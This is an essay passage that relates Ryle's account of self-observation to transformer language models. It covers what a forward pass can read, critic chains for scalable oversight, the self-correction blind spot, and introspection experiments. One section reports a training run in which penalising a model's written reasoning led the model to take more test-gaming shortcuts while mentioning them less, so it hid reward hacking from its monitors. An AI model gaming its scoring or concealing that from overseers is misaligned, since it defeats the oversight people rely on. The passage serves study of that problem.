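4. A separate step picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The next pass starts from that token.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on how models reason about chess, calls the end of this process a collapse because it reduces a whole vector to a single word.

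The model's layers finish computing before a token is drawn, so that pass contains no record of which token was chosen. Suppose the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 51 per cent and "Thursday" 49 per cent, and "Thursday" is drawn. The model gets this result in the next pass, when it reads the word as input, as if a speaker had to listen to herself to find out what she had said.

### What one pass can read of another

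Attention in layer *k* can read the vectors that earlier tokens had on entering that layer, but not the vectors that layer *k* or any layer above it computed from them.

For example, a model with three layers processes a text of three tokens in three passes, A, B and C, one for each token. A0 is the vector that the first token starts with, and A1, A2 and A3 are its vectors after each layer. B0 to B3 and C0 to C3 are the corresponding vectors for the second and third tokens.

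| Step in pass C | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | A0, B0, C0 | C1 |
| Layer 2 | A1, B1, C1 | C2 |
| Layer 3 | A2, B2, C2 | C3 |
| Choice of the next token | C3 | The fourth token |

No layer takes A3, B3 or C3 as input. If the model wrote the second token itself, it drew that token from probabilities computed from A3, and B0 is just the token's starting vector. A3 can therefore affect later passes only through that one token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, as much information as the results of 17 coin tosses.

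Within pass C, layer 2 can register what layer 1 did, and layer 3 can register what layer 2 did, but no later layer can register what layer 3 did. Ryle called this pattern penultimacy. It limits what a pass could comment on, but it doesn't show that the layers comment on anything, since a layer can read a vector without assessing it.

In Ryle's cases, a person's next act can observe what the last one missed. The singing-master, for example, can parody his latest sound one sound later. In a transformer, the fourth token's pass can read A2, B2 and C2, but neither it nor any later pass can read C3.

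This often makes little difference, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so C2 may already contain most of what is in C3. It matters more for the lower layers of a tall stack, because they cannot use anything that the upper layers worked out in earlier passes. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where a certain composer was born. The model has to find the country before it can find the capital. If it finds the country only near the top of the stack, too few layers remain to find the capital, and the lower layers of the next pass cannot use the result. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment on such two-step questions, in which copying the late result back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of the failures.

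### A limit that engineers can remove

Logic does not require these limits on what a transformer can read. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) complained that in a transformer "a submodule never looks at its own output", and they built one in which it can. Their design merges the vectors from all the layers of a pass into a single memory vector, which every layer can read in later passes. In a test of working out where someone ends up on a small grid after 100 random steps and turns, the ordinary transformer was right 68 per cent of the time and the new design 100 per cent.

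Tirosh and colleagues send less information back. Their model passes on the chosen token and a weighted list of up to 1,024 leading candidates, so the next pass could use the fact that "Thursday" was chosen only narrowly. They trained very small, two-layer models to follow a series of rearrangements of five objects. An ordinary transformer of that size did no better than guessing on series of 12 rearrangements, even after eight times as much training. The model with feedback got every 12-step series right, although it had learned from an ordinary transformer that got only 3 per cent of them right.

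Neither design lets a pass read its own final state. The memory vector and the list of candidates exist only once the top layer has finished, so the next pass is the first that can use them. Without these designs, later passes would never receive this information. The delay of one pass matches Ryle's account, in which only a later act can observe an act of self-observation.

An ordinary transformer can remedy this more slowly by writing things down. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes chain of thought, or written step-by-step reasoning, as a way of passing information from higher layers to lower ones, one token at a time. Once the text contains "the composer was born in Finland", every later pass can use those words from the bottom layer up.

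Ryle was probably right, against the "intellectualists", that people can act without first putting the act into words. An ordinary transformer, however, comes close to fitting the intellectualist picture. Its later passes can use the results of its middle layers directly, but they receive the results of its top layer only as words.

### Critics of critics

A critic is a model, or a further call to the same model, that evaluates a finished output. It can read every token, including the last. As in Ryle's series of book reviews, the newest criticism is always one that no critic has evaluated. Ryle's argument does not settle whether adding another criticism is worthwhile.

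Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suspected that criticising a criticism is easier than criticising the original work, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. They tested this on people and on models in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. If they are right, people who could not judge an AI system's work directly might still be able to supervise the system by judging its criticisms of that work.

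Thirty-two graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 for each test, with up to 20 minutes for each question. Some answered from scratch. Others first read two people's answers and reasoning. At the next level, participants also read two criticisms of those answers, and at the level above that, two criticisms of the criticisms. In a second experiment, the same participants judged the work of two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, one with about 7 billion adjustable numbers and the other with about 72 billion. The questions in this experiment were too hard for most of the participants.

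The table gives the percentage of questions that the human participants got right.

| Test, and whose work they judged | From scratch | Judging answers | Judging criticisms | Judging criticisms of criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, other people's | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics, other people's | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model's | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
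| Harder mathematics, larger model's | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Harder English, smaller model's | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Harder English, larger model's | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people judged other people, every further level helped, but the higher levels also took more work. A person who judges two criticisms relies on two answers and two criticisms, so her verdict takes about as much effort in total as five separate answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared this method with a majority vote among people who judged the answers directly, using the same total effort. Across the five tests at this level, judging criticisms beat the vote by 4 percentage points in mathematics, 2.6 in puzzles about figures, 1 in a civil service examination and 0.2 in English, and tied with it in Chinese reading. Much of the apparent benefit of the second level came from having more people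 at work. The top level did better in the same comparison, but its lead over a vote at the level below was two or three questions out of 64.

Results were less regular when people judged the models' work. Reading the models' answers and criticisms helped people a great deal with questions they could not have answered alone, but going from criticisms to criticisms of criticisms lowered their accuracy in three cases out of four.

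Wen and colleagues also had models judge their own answers, then judge those judgements, and so on, and found that this did little to improve on the first answers. One comparison suggests why. When a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 judged two wrong answers, it reached the right answer 1.1 per cent of the time. When one of the two was right, it did so 55.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than choosing between them at random. Two levels further up, the figures were 1.3 and 52.3 per cent, so the higher critics mostly passed on the answers they received.

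The models made some gains on questions that were hard for them. The same model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 31.7 to 35.9 per cent over three levels of criticism. Part of that rise may be regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected questions on which the first answers did badly. Another model, Gemma 2, did best at the first level of criticism on two of three tests and lost some of the gain at higher levels.

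All these critics, human and machine, could see the earlier work and had to answer the original question. The experiment therefore measures how much each level of criticism helps in getting the answer right, more than how well anyone can judge a judgement. But developers care most about that help, so another critic is worth adding if it brings knowledge or evidence that the earlier ones lacked, and a copy of the same model reading the same text may bring neither.

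### The same mistake, one's own and another's

Ryle claimed that people's comments on their own acts are the same in kind as their comments on other people's, and have the same faults. This is hard to test on people, because no two people make exactly the same mistake in exactly the same circumstances. It is easy to test on a language model. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the model, so a researcher can put the same mistake after either marker.

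In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether 14 openly available models, not specially trained in long step-by-step reasoning, would correct mistakes placed in the user's part of a conversation or in their own. The mistakes ranged from trivial ones to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. In one example, the wrong answer given for 1 + 1 was 3. When it appeared in the user's part, the model said it was incorrect and explained why. When it appeared in the model's own part, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

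Tsui measured the difference with what he called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake ÷ accuracy after the user's mistake)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the mistake is the user's, and in 20 of 100 when the mistake is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. The average blind spot of the 14 models was 64.5 per cent.

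The models treated their own mistakes very differently from other people's, but this doesn't count against Ryle, who thought people were less able to be neutral about themselves. He denied that self-commentary draws on a special source of knowledge. In this experiment it could not have done so, because the two conversations differed only in their markers, and the model had never produced the mistake that Tsui wrote into its turn.

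The models also had the ability to correct the mistake in both cases. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent on average, with no change to the model. In two smaller models, he calculated how the internal vectors differed between the two conditions. Subtracting that difference while a model processed its "own" mistakes made it correct more of them. Adding "Wait" barely changed the vectors in that direction, so at least two separate mechanisms seem to be involved.

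Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that teach models to hold conversations. People who write these examples usually supply polished answers, and the typical example in several widely used collections contains no word, such as "Wait" or "However", that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained one model further on 5,306 examples of this kind, most of them unrelated to mathematics, its blind spot fell by 76 per cent. Models already trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and a few were slightly better at correcting their own mistakes than the user's.

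Ryle's argument does not explain the model's failure to correct its mistake, because the mistake was complete and visible before the model had any chance to correct it. Training produced that failure, and different training largely removes it. The limit Ryle describes is different, because no training will enable a correction to check itself. If a model writes "Wait, the answer is 4", the check on whether 4 is right has to come in a later token or a later call.

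Tsui acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate the effect of whose mistake it is from the effect of where it appears. The model responds to a mistake in the user's turn with a fresh reply, whereas a mistake in its own turn comes in the middle of an answer, where it may stop. This matters for the comparison with people, because some of the blind spot may resemble a speaker's reluctance to interrupt herself more than blindness to her own faults.

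The average of 64.5 per cent also does not show how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui tested models on mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. They missed most of the mistakes whether these were presented as their own or the user's, perhaps because they did not know the right answer. That fits Ryle's view rather well, since not knowing the answer makes it hard to comment accurately on anyone's work, not just one's own.

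### Punishing what a model writes about itself

A language model's written reasoning contains many comments on what the model is doing, such as a remark that it is about to take a shortcut. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and may be tempted to penalise any they find. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on how such penalties can affect the reasoning.

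In training, a model gets a score for each solution, and it can sometimes raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. A programming model might take a shortcut such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's analysis of one small training run, not part of any production model, in which the scoring also took the written reasoning into account. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

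A manager who docks people's pay for admitting they cut corners will hear fewer admissions, but people may cut just as many corners. Google had some evidence that pressure on the model's reasoning caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning.

The silent shortcuts left traces in the solutions, where the researchers could look for them. Ryle thought we should likewise treat people's accounts of themselves as testimony to compare with what they do. The result makes it less safe to supervise a model with critics that see only its reasoning. If training has made that reasoning less candid, a long series of such critics will be no better placed than the first.

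A model's reports may also reflect internal states that have not yet appeared in its text. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He told models that he might insert a "thought" into their internal activity, and on some trials he added a pattern associated with a particular concept. Models sometimes reported that something was there and named it correctly, as Claude Opus 4.1 did for the concept of writing in capital letters. It reported an inserted thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred one, so later layers were presumably responding to what the insertion had done to earlier ones. A forward pass allows this kind of access to its earlier steps, but not to its last. Lindsey warns that colourful details in the reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishments.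 The newer study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses much the same task. Its prompt tells the model that half the trials are controls with nothing inserted, and its grading distinguishes reporting that there was a thought from naming the right one.

### Replaying a pass and holding back an answer

Ryle's singing-master cannot sing the same note twice in exactly the same state of mind. An engineer can reproduce a language model's forward pass much more closely. She can save every vector in it, including the top layer's, which the model does not use in later passes, or she can save only the text and run the pass again. If the arithmetic is exactly the same, the second run will produce the same vectors, and also the same token if she recorded the random draw and reuses it.

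This removes several difficulties that affect people's knowledge of their own pasts. The record does not fade, and if the engineer keeps the original, she can detect any later addition like the runner's imaginary glasses. She can also change one thing and keep the rest the same, as Tsui did when he moved a mistake from one speaker to the other. Nobody can return a person to the moment before a decision to find out what they would have done if someone else had made the suggestion.

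Even a perfect record has to be interpreted, and a few thousand numbers are much harder to interpret than a page of a diary. Replay makes every past step available for inspection, but it doesn't make any step inspect itself. If the engineer gives the model a description of its own saved vectors, the model will process it in new passes, and the description won't cover the final vectors of those passes.

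The other difference is that a system can hold back an answer until a critic has approved it. A woman who leaves an angry letter overnight does something similar, but she has to remember not to post it, and she may still be angry in the morning. A developer can make approval mandatory and assign the review to a critic that had no part in writing the answer.

Suppose that one draft in 100 contains a serious mistake and the critic misses one such mistake in ten. About one draft in 1,000 will then go out with a serious mistake. A second critic with the same record would reduce this to one in 10,000 if its failures were independent of the first critic's. If the second critic is a copy that misses exactly the same mistakes, it catches nothing new and the figure stays at one in 1,000.

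The last critic's approval releases the answer, and nothing has reviewed that approval when it takes effect. If the developer requires a person to confirm it, that person's confirmation becomes the unreviewed act. The person may also be less help at the end of a long chain than earlier in it. In three of the four cases where Wen and colleagues' participants judged a model's work, those who read criticisms of the criticisms did worse than those who read only the criticisms.
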